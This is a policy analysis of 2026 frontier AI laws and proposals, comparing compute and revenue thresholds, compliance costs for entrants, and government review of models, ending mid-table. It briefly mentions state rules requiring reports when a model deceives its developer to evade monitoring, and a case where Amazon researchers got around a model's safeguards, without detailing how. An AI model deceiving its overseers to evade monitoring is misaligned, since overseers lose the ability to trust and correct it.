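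In July the two sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, which is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP but changes the financial test. A large developer is one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. For a "very large" developer, which took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, a licensed outside body would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

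Anthropic's own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold would have no duties under it.

### Three invented developers

Three invented developers illustrate the differences. The first has revenue of $40 billion a year, has trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and has spent more than $10 billion on AI in three years. The other two are startups.

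| Law or proposal | $40 billion revenue, 10²⁷ FLOP | $80 million revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $30 million revenue, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Basic model reports, incident reports | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours | Basic model reports, incident reports in 72 hours | Nothing |
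| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus independent audits | Basic reports | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, security | The same, unless it rebuts the presumption | The same, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Great American AI Act draft | Framework, model and incident reports, licensed audits | Model and incident reports | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, yearly audit, licensed assessment | Lightest tier, or framework and yearly audit if it has spent $1 billion in three years | Nothing |
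| Anthropic's framework | Framework, risk reports every six months, independent evaluation | Nothing, unless it spends over $1 billion a year | Nothing, unless it spends over $1 billion a year |

Only the EU act puts full duties on the smallest developer. That developer has a good case for an exemption because its model used about a thirtieth of the compute used for leading models, and the case gets easier to make as leading models use more. But it has to prepare the evidence and persuade the Commission, while California's law doesn't require a developer of the same size to prove anything.

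The second developer's treatment varies most. Training its model would take about 56 million hours on a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. A startup could raise that much and still have spent well under $1 billion in three years, which would keep it in the lightest tier of the FRONTIER Act. Several such runs, plus staff and failed experiments, would push its spending over $1 billion.

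The entrants most likely to challenge the leaders are better funded than either startup. One might earn $300 million a year in revenue and spend $2 billion a year on AI. The state laws would treat it as small until its revenue passed $500 million, while the FRONTIER Act would treat it as large and Anthropic's framework would cover it in full. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would also cover it before its revenue was large. Covering such entrants early is better for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much revenue it earns.

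The FRONTIER Act would still miss some big spenders. A developer must pass both the spending and revenue tests to count as large, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lightest tier. The act also counts spending on security and model evaluation toward the $1 billion threshold, so a more careful developer reaches that threshold slightly sooner.

California's revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A carmaker or retailer with sales of $10 billion would become a large frontier developer the first time it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's framework counts only AI revenue, so it would not cover such a company until that revenue became large or its AI spending passed $1 billion a year. Rich companies from other industries are among the few that could afford to enter, and California's exemption does not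 apply to them.

### How a fixed line drifts

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year because compute gets cheaper. On the same assumptions about chips and rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. If the price of compute fell by 30 per cent a year, the same run would cost about $12 million five years later. Many developers that nobody had in mind when the law passed could then afford it.

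The Biden administration first used the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had exceeded it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, that roughly 30 notable models will pass the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch had already counted more than 30 models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by June 2025.

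Maldonado concludes that a compute threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. That is true of models, but 200 models could come from a few dozen developers, because a leading company may release several in a year. In the three states, most of the developers with revenue under $500 million would have only the lighter duties. The growing number of covered models is a bigger problem in the EU, where a startup that crosses the threshold has no revenue exemption.

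The counts are also uncertain. Many leading developers no longer disclose how much compute they used, so Epoch has to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. Anyone checking whether a law is keeping entrants below its compute threshold has to rely on the same estimates.

Revenue thresholds also become outdated, though more slowly. With inflation at 3 per cent, $500 million in ten years would buy what about $370 million buys today, so the exemption would shrink by about a quarter in real terms. Anthropic's framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation. Fast growth in AI sales will probably matter more than inflation, since many companies could pass $500 million while remaining far behind the leaders.

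Lawmakers can correct for drift by letting officials change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the compute and dollar thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This would prevent an official from lowering a threshold to cover new entrants, but Congress would have to pass a new law if smaller models became dangerous.

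### Capable models below the line

Smaller models may well become dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Suppose better methods each year halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Training a model as capable as today's leaders, which now takes 10²⁷ FLOP, would take about 6 × 10²⁵ in four years. The model would fall below the compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and its developer could release it without a report.

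A developer can also start from an existing model. Distillation, or training on another model's output, takes far less compute than learning the same skills from raw text. Maldonado lists three other shortcuts. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely, pruning deletes weights that matter little, and sparse upcycling converts a model into one that uses only part of its network for each query. All of these can produce a model that keeps much of the original's ability with a fraction of the compute.

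These methods help entrants by making a capable model cheaper to build and keeping it below the threshold. But an entrant that distils needs a strong model to learn from, and the incumbents own most of those. Anthropic's framework would require covered developers to monitor for unauthorised distillation, and would set up channels for them to report it to the government and to one another. That proposal could keep entrants out more than a threshold does, because it would help the leading companies act together against the cheapest way of catching up. Anthropic presents it as security against theft, and copying a model's abilities without its safeguards is a real danger.

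Entrants who build on an open-weight model may have the opposite problem. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to new tasks). On a literal reading, a startup that spent $1 million adapting somebody else's 10²⁶ FLOP model would have a frontier model. It is less clear whether the startup "trained" that model, as the act's definition of a frontier developer requires. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 on a similar question, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A clear rule like this is especially useful to small companies, for which a mistake about their legal duties could do serious harm.

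### The dispute over 10²⁵

The sharpest argument about thresholds in 2026 is over a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and sent to congressional offices, and that leaked in October. 24/7 Wall St. quotes David Sacks as writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they were limited to "true frontier companies", but that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes reports that he objected again on 30 November, saying that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so the costs would reach smaller firms and independent developers.

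Sacks is right that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run is no longer at the frontier. Renting the chips for one would cost about $7 million on the assumptions above, an amount many startups could pay. If compute were the only test, the bill would cover developers with no chance of building a leading model.

But Anthropic's framework has the second test. A startup that trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model would have no obligations unless it also earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on it. So Sacks's objection depends on whether the leaked draft kept that test. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of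 federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Both statements suggest that the draft kept the test, but neither confirms it.

If it did, the compute threshold would exclude almost no company that meets the revenue threshold, since any company that earns $500 million from AI can afford a $7 million training run. Lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would then mostly add models from companies that are already rich. The leading developers would have to test their mid-sized models as well as their largest. The lower threshold would also cover established software companies that train modest models and sell a lot of AI products. This is the most plausible version of Sacks's warning about Silicon Valley, and it doesn't concern startups.

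Anthropic favors the lower threshold because capable models may need less compute in future. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Its framework also says that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on what models can do. Maldonado, arguing from the industry side, similarly wants a federal standards body to write and update a definition based on capability. Under such a definition, an entrant with harmless models would be exempt however much compute they took. But it would have to test the models to find out whether they were harmless, and testing is one of the costs that an exemption is supposed to spare it.

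The billion-dollar spending threshold is more likely to cover an entrant than the compute threshold is. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". The magazine replied that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, so a handful of promising startups arguably could. Fernandez is right about nearly all startups, but the few exceptions are the ones that might displace Anthropic.

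Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the bill would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Neither side has stressed the effect on small developers. California's law imposes light duties on every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP, while Anthropic's framework imposes none on developers below its financial threshold. If the bill followed the framework, the second invented startup would lose its current duties, even though the framework's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's.

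### Staying just under the line

A company near any threshold has a reason to stay below it. Suppose that passing $500 million in revenue adds $10 million a year in compliance costs, the invented figure used earlier, and that the company keeps 20 per cent of each extra dollar as profit. It would need another $50 million in revenue to cover those costs. A company that expected its revenue to settle between $500 million and $550 million would make more profit by stopping at $500 million.

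Economists have measured this effect in French labour law, where many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a works council to represent staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees, then a sharp drop. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Workers lost the most, large firms lost a little, and small firms gained.

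That result doesn't fit the critics' view that regulation favors large firms. It does show another way a rule could protect incumbents, since some of the French firms that stopped at 49 employees might otherwise have grown into serious competitors. However, part of the bulge may come from firms that under-reported their staff instead of turning down growth, and other French records show a smaller bulge. AI developers would have similar room to under-report training compute, which is also hard to measure.

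The French labour evidence probably overstates the problem for AI revenue thresholds. The owners of a firm with 49 employees may be content to keep it that size for decades. An AI company whose revenue doubles every year goes from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and no sensible investor would want it to stop growing to save $10 million. The cost of the French rules also rises with each worker hired, while a fixed compliance cost matters less the further a company expects to grow past the threshold.

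A compute threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer chooses the size of its training run in advance. A software company with $2 billion in revenue could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations under California's law, or use 1.2 × 10²⁶ and need a full safety framework. The larger model would be only slightly better, so many companies would choose the smaller one. But no company could reach today's frontier while staying under the threshold, because that takes ten times as much compute as the threshold allows. The threshold would mostly hold back companies that wanted a useful mid-sized model, and competition would lose the few of them that might later have competed at the frontier.

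Legislators can make the increase in duties at a threshold smaller. The FRONTIER Act's tiers phase in the duties, and its three-year window makes one good year less likely to push a company over a threshold. A developer that becomes large would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and neither duty would apply until the act had been in force for a year. That is short for a first audit, but a company can anticipate crossing a threshold because both money tests use totals from its own accounts. In the EU, a startup whose next model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP goes straight from the ordinary duties for general-purpose models to the full set for systemic risk, unless the Commission accepts its rebuttal.

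## What compliance costs and who can bear it

A safety law's thresholds decide which developers it covers, but the harm to an entrant that crosses one depends on what the law requires. The leading companies were doing much of the required work anyway. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation, includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a voluntary industry practice. An entrant that grows past the threshold has to build what the incumbents have had for years, although it can copy from their published frameworks.

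### What a covered developer has to do

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue below $500 million has a short list of duties. When it releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A model card, the summary that developers usually publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Most of the safety incidents it must report involve actual harm, such as an injury after somebody steals a model's weights. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the model does so outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

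A large developer must also write a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send state officials a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its own models internally.

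The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they register by filing a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The filing mostly lists addresses, owners and contacts, and officials don't assess the model, so registration demands far less than a licence would. But it requires more of private companies than of listed ones, and entrants are usually private. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a listed company names only holders of at least 50 per cent.

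Illinois's yearly outside audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied. The auditor does not judge whether the safety framework is good enough.

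In the EU, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also test it, write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. According to CSIS, developers who sign the code must use outside evaluators unless their model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. The first exception could help an entrant more than a leader, because a model behind the frontier is more likely to resemble one already considered safe.

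### Which costs stay the same at any size

| Duty | What drives the cost | Does it shrink for a smaller developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | One document per company, revised yearly | Hardly |
| Risk assessment | Number of new models and of dangers to test for | Only if it releases fewer models |
| Incident reports | Having staff ready to spot and report an incident | Hardly |
| Security | Value of the model to a thief, number of staff and sites | Partly |
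| Outside audit | Hours needed to check documents and controls | Partly |
| Share of the regulator's costs | The formula that divides them | Depends on the formula |

Risk assessment is the clearest fixed cost. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes as long for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Incumbents pay for more tests because they release more models, but the tests take up a much smaller share of their revenue.

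Security may cost more than everything else, since a capable model attracts thieves regardless of how much its owner earns. The state laws require a large developer to describe its security practices and follow them, but they set no minimum standard. Most of the framework works the same way, so an entrant can limit its costs by promising less. This makes the laws easier to comply with but weaker as safety rules.

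The regulator's costs could fall unevenly on developers. The New York act and the Illinois bill both divide them among large developers "pro rata" without stating the basis for the shares. Suppose, with invented figures, that the regulator costs $5 million a year and ten developers share the cost. Equal shares would be $500,000 each. If shares instead followed revenue, a developer with $600 million of the group's combined $200 billion would pay $15,000.

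In both texts, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that an earlier version of RAISE would have set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

### Where the cost estimates come from

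People arguing about the cost of AI rules repeatedly cite two figures from the debate over the EU AI Act, neither of which is about frontier models. One is an overhead of up to 17 per cent, and the other is a compliance bill of up to €400,000.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the €400,000 figure to "some AI systems and models". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) mentions only AI systems, and credits the 17 per cent figure to a 2021 paper by Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Their paper explained a study that CEPS helped prepare for the European Commission. The study estimated that, for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, such as software for screening job applicants, meeting every requirement from scratch would add about €29,000, or 17 per cent. Laurer and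 colleagues stressed that this was a maximum, because many companies already did some of the work. The draft act of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, so the study could not have estimated the cost of such rules.

The €400,000 figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft act. In 2021 it calculated that a company with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to that much if it deployed a high-risk system. Most of the money was for a quality management system, the internal procedures that makers of medical devices and many other regulated products already have.

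The 17 per cent figure can be misleading when applied to frontier training. On the earlier assumptions about chips and rent, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $700 million, so 17 per cent would be $119 million, far more than any duty in the state laws would cost.

The most specific estimate for the frontier laws themselves comes from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Its *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that the first year of compliance with RAISE would take between 1,070 and 2,810 hours, or about one full-time employee's work. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs between $160,000 and $420,000. AEI's analyst got the figures by asking chatbots to read the act, before the 2026 amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

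AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* used the same method to compare chatbots' estimates with official ones for a California privacy rule on risk assessments. The state estimated that compliance would take 120 hours in the first year, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. AEI concludes that the official figures may be too optimistic. They may be, since officials have a reason to understate the burden of their rules, but chatbot estimates that differ sixfold can't establish that.

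In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies training models above 10²⁶ FLOP report every quarter on their training and safety tests. It estimated that the reports would take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies and that no more than 15 companies would have to file them, an average of about 330 hours each if all 15 did. The estimate covered only the reporting, not the tests, and the rule never took effect. Debate over SB 53, the Illinois act and the EU's Code of Practice has included few cost estimates.

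### The price of an audit

The audit is the duty whose cost is hardest to estimate, because nobody has yet carried out a mandatory one under Illinois law. Financial audits give some idea of how such costs vary with company size. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the median public company worth $75 million or less had paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, about nine times the 13 cents paid by the median company worth more than $1 billion. Congress eventually exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the costliest part, an auditor's separate opinion on their internal controls.

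Illinois avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The number of auditors may matter more than the size of the fee. Few firms have experts in frontier model safety and no financial tie to any developer, and a leading company could book most of their time. The EU's code makes an exception for a developer that cannot find an auditor, but the Senate's text does not. An earlier version of SB 53 would have started audits in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The later start would have given more firms time to enter the business.

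### Two million dollars a year

An illustrative compliance cost of $2 million a year covers AEI's highest estimate of staff time, an audit, some extra testing and a share of the regulator's costs. Earlier examples used a higher figure of $10 million. As a share of spending, the burden looks alarming for the companies that spend the least.

| Yearly budget | Burden of $2 million | Full duties in the three states? | Full duties in the EU? |
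| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| $100 million | 2% | No, basic reports at most | Yes, if it trains above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $5 million | 40% | No | No, unless the Commission designates its model |

A company with a $5 million budget would lose 40 per cent of it if it had to comply, but it pays nothing in the United States, where the rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training such a model costs about $70 million. The company could not afford to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP either, because that costs about $7 million.

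For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a compliance cost of $2 million is at most 0.4 per cent of revenue, and a cost of $10 million is at most 2 per cent. The duties would have to cost $50 million a year to reach a tenth of revenue at the threshold.

The EU has no revenue test, so a startup that spends $20 million a year, including $7 million on a training run just above 10²⁵ FLOP, would bear the compliance cost unless it persuaded the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk. A $2 million cost would take 10 per cent of its budget. Yew and colleagues note that the act allows some duties to vary with the size of the developer, which might reduce the cost, depending on what the Commission accepts.

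### Compliance against the cost of training

Compliance costs little compared with computing. *SB 53 FAQs*, written while the bill was before the legislature, estimated that a training run at the bill's compute threshold would cost in the "high tens of millions of dollars", which agrees with the $70 million estimate. For a $700 million training run, $2 million of compliance equals 0.3 per cent of the cost. If the price of compute fell by 30 per cent in a year, the same run would cost $210 million less, about a hundred times the compliance cost. Changes in chip prices, or in how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP, will therefore affect entry far more than paperwork on this scale.

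A small cost could still matter if many possible entrants expected only a small profit. If the expected lifetime profits of 100 possible entrants were spread evenly between a loss of $500 million and a gain of $500 million, fifty would enter without any rule. Ten years of compliance at $2 million a year would total $20 million and deter two of them. At $10 million a year, the total would be $100 million and ten would stay out. Exemptions reduce the number deterred in both cases, because a company pays the full cost only after its revenue passes the threshold.

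The critics' argument therefore holds only if the duties cost tens of millions a year or delay a product. A startup that spends $30 million a month while it waits loses more from a one-month delay than from ten years of the $2 million annual cost, but the state reporting laws impose no such delay.

### What happened under the GDPR

Critics often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, as proof that rules with fixed costs favour large companies. The law covers almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data and gives small firms little relief.

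Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. The researchers estimated that the long-run loss of new apps would reduce the benefit to users by about a third. However, the law affected nearly the whole store at once, so they had no unaffected group of apps to compare, and Google's removal of neglected apps could explain some of the change.

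Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supply them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent on a standard index. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared. The early effect supports the critics, but the reversal suggests that websites had cut suppliers as a precaution and brought them back when few penalties followed.

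Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) studied company accounts in 61 countries and 34 industries, comparing firms by how much their industry sold to the EU. They found that exposure to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reduced profits by about 8 per cent and sales by about 2 per cent. The much larger fall in profits suggests that costs rose. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while the effects on the largest technology companies were small or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

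Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng (2024) used records from a large cloud computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less processing, compared with similar American firms. The researchers calculated that the law acted like a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data. Because this cost grew with the amount of data a firm used, not all of the GDPR's damage can count as evidence about fixed costs.

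The GDPR results are strong evidence against imposing a fixed cost on everyone. They apply less well to the frontier laws, because a typical app earns so little that a modest legal bill can exceed everything it will ever make. A developer above the $500 million revenue threshold could pay that bill much more easily. The results apply more directly to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP rule, which has no revenue test, and to any future American law without one.

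### What happened to cement plants

Cement is a closer match to frontier AI because a cement plant is expensive to build and only a few companies serve each regional market. Stephen Ryan (2012) studied how the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act affected the industry. He built a model in which companies decide each year whether to enter, expand or close, and estimated their costs from plant records for the 1980s and 1990s.

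Ryan found that the amendments significantly raised the entry costs that a company cannot recover if it later leaves the industry. Fewer companies entered, which reduced competition and raised prices. He estimated that buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion, before counting any benefit from cleaner air. In his model, incumbents gained from the law because protection from new competitors was worth more to them than the cost of compliance. A conventional estimate, which adds up what companies spend on compliance, would have shown them losing.

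This is good evidence that the critics' mechanism can work in a concentrated industry, though the size of the loss depends on his model of how companies would have behaved without the amendments. The case also differs from frontier AI because the cement rules raised the cost of a new plant, while existing plants kept operating for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an incumbent has to repeat its assessments with each release. The American state laws also place the heaviest duties on companies that are already large. A law that exempted existing models and required tests only from new developers would be much more like the cement rules.

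### Costs that reach exempt companies

A company that is exempt from a law may still have to meet its standards if customers demand it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under RAISE. But a bank that receives an audited safety report from a leading developer may ask a smaller developer for one too. The websites that dropped small suppliers after the GDPR did something similar, choosing the suppliers they thought safest. An entrant that wants large corporate customers might therefore pay for an audit years before Illinois requires one.

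Startups that build on a leading developer's model could also pay indirectly, through higher prices. The increase would be tiny, because even a developer that passed on the whole $2 million would spread it over billions of dollars in sales.

Differences between state laws also add a cost, though so far a small one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws nearly identical apart from the audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the remaining differences between California's and New York's laws, such as reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections. A developer that meets the shortest deadline automatically meets the others. New York's law and the Illinois Senate's text also let officials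 accept equivalent federal incident reports, so one set of reports could eventually serve several governments.

The patchwork would cost entrants more if the states stopped copying one another's exemptions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state's new AI office can write rules, so New York's requirements could grow. CSIS reports that a Michigan bill would require outside audits of developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models in the past year. The bill has no revenue test and is not close to passing. If it passed, a startup with no sales that spent $150 million a year on computing would need an audit to operate in Michigan, while California, New York and Illinois would still treat it as too small to need one.

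## Licences and government approval before release

A developer that only has to report to the government or undergo an audit can release its model without anyone's permission, but one that needs a licence must wait for official approval, so an official can stop the release by doing nothing. A waiting period is a middle option, in which the developer notifies the regulator and may go ahead after a set time unless the regulator objects. American drug companies can begin human trials 30 days after filing their plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objects, but they cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

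Waiting for approval costs an entrant more than an incumbent, because the incumbent can keep selling its previous model. At the $30 million a month assumed earlier, a startup with no other product would spend about $45 million during a six-week review.

The official's power to refuse a licence could deter a startup even if applying were free and quick. Suppose a startup spends $200 million building a model and expects to earn $250 million from it if it is approved. If the chance of refusal is *p*, its expected profit in millions of dollars is 250 × (1 − *p*) − 200. When *p* is 20 per cent, the expected profit is zero and the startup has no reason to build the model. A decision before training would spare a refused startup the $200 million, but officials would have no model to test. They would have to judge the company's plans, staff and security instead, and an established developer would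 usually look safer.

### What the developers have proposed

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also said he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects. Marc Andreessen's essay comparing AI chief executives to bootleggers appeared the following month. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. This reversal is slight evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted licences mainly for protection, though a new administration had taken office by then and Altman may have adapted to it.

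By the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers had each proposed some form of outside approval. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Demis Hassabis published a plan on 14 July for a FINRA-style Frontier AI Standards Body, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its tests before release would be voluntary at first, but could later become binding rules on who may sell the most powerful models. An entrant could ignore the body while the tests were voluntary, at the risk of losing cautious customers, but under binding rules it would need approval from an organisation that its largest competitors paid for.

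Altman's more recent proposal, in the *Financial Times*, is for an American-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries or companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Axios compares the proposal to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum could exclude a careful startup because its home country had failed to qualify, or cut off a startup that builds on another company's frontier model.

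The agency that Dario Amodei wants could block releases from the day it opened, and its power might work as either a licence or a veto. If developers had to wait for the agency to finish its tests, they would in practice need a licence. If they could release a model unless the agency found an unacceptable risk in time, the agency would have a veto, and slow testing would not delay releases.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, doubts that release is the right time to check a model. She told Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that companies are in such a hurry to launch that testing or approval before release could easily be rushed. She would assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, which would also cover models that a company uses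 but never sells. This would suit entrants too, because an assessment on a fixed schedule doesn't delay a product.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers could still release models without a certificate, but if the legal protection were valuable, uncertified startups might struggle to get insurance or corporate customers.

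### How the government reviewed models in 2026

Congress passed no licensing law in 2026, but officials reviewed the leading models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, did most of the testing. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

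On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up a voluntary process in which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order says it authorises no mandatory licence, and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

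*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. If a model earns most of its money in the six months before a better one replaces it, 90 days would use up half of that time, 30 days a sixth and 14 days about a thirteenth.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Axios, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models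 from everyone.

The complaint had come from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company took its concern to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute.

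To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company promised staff and computing power for government testing, and that its co-founder Tom Brown met the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

OpenAI had spent a month showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government when officials asked it to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access at first, and the government approved each of them. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that this amounted to approval, saying that "no such permission is required or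 granted".

| Model | Restriction | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
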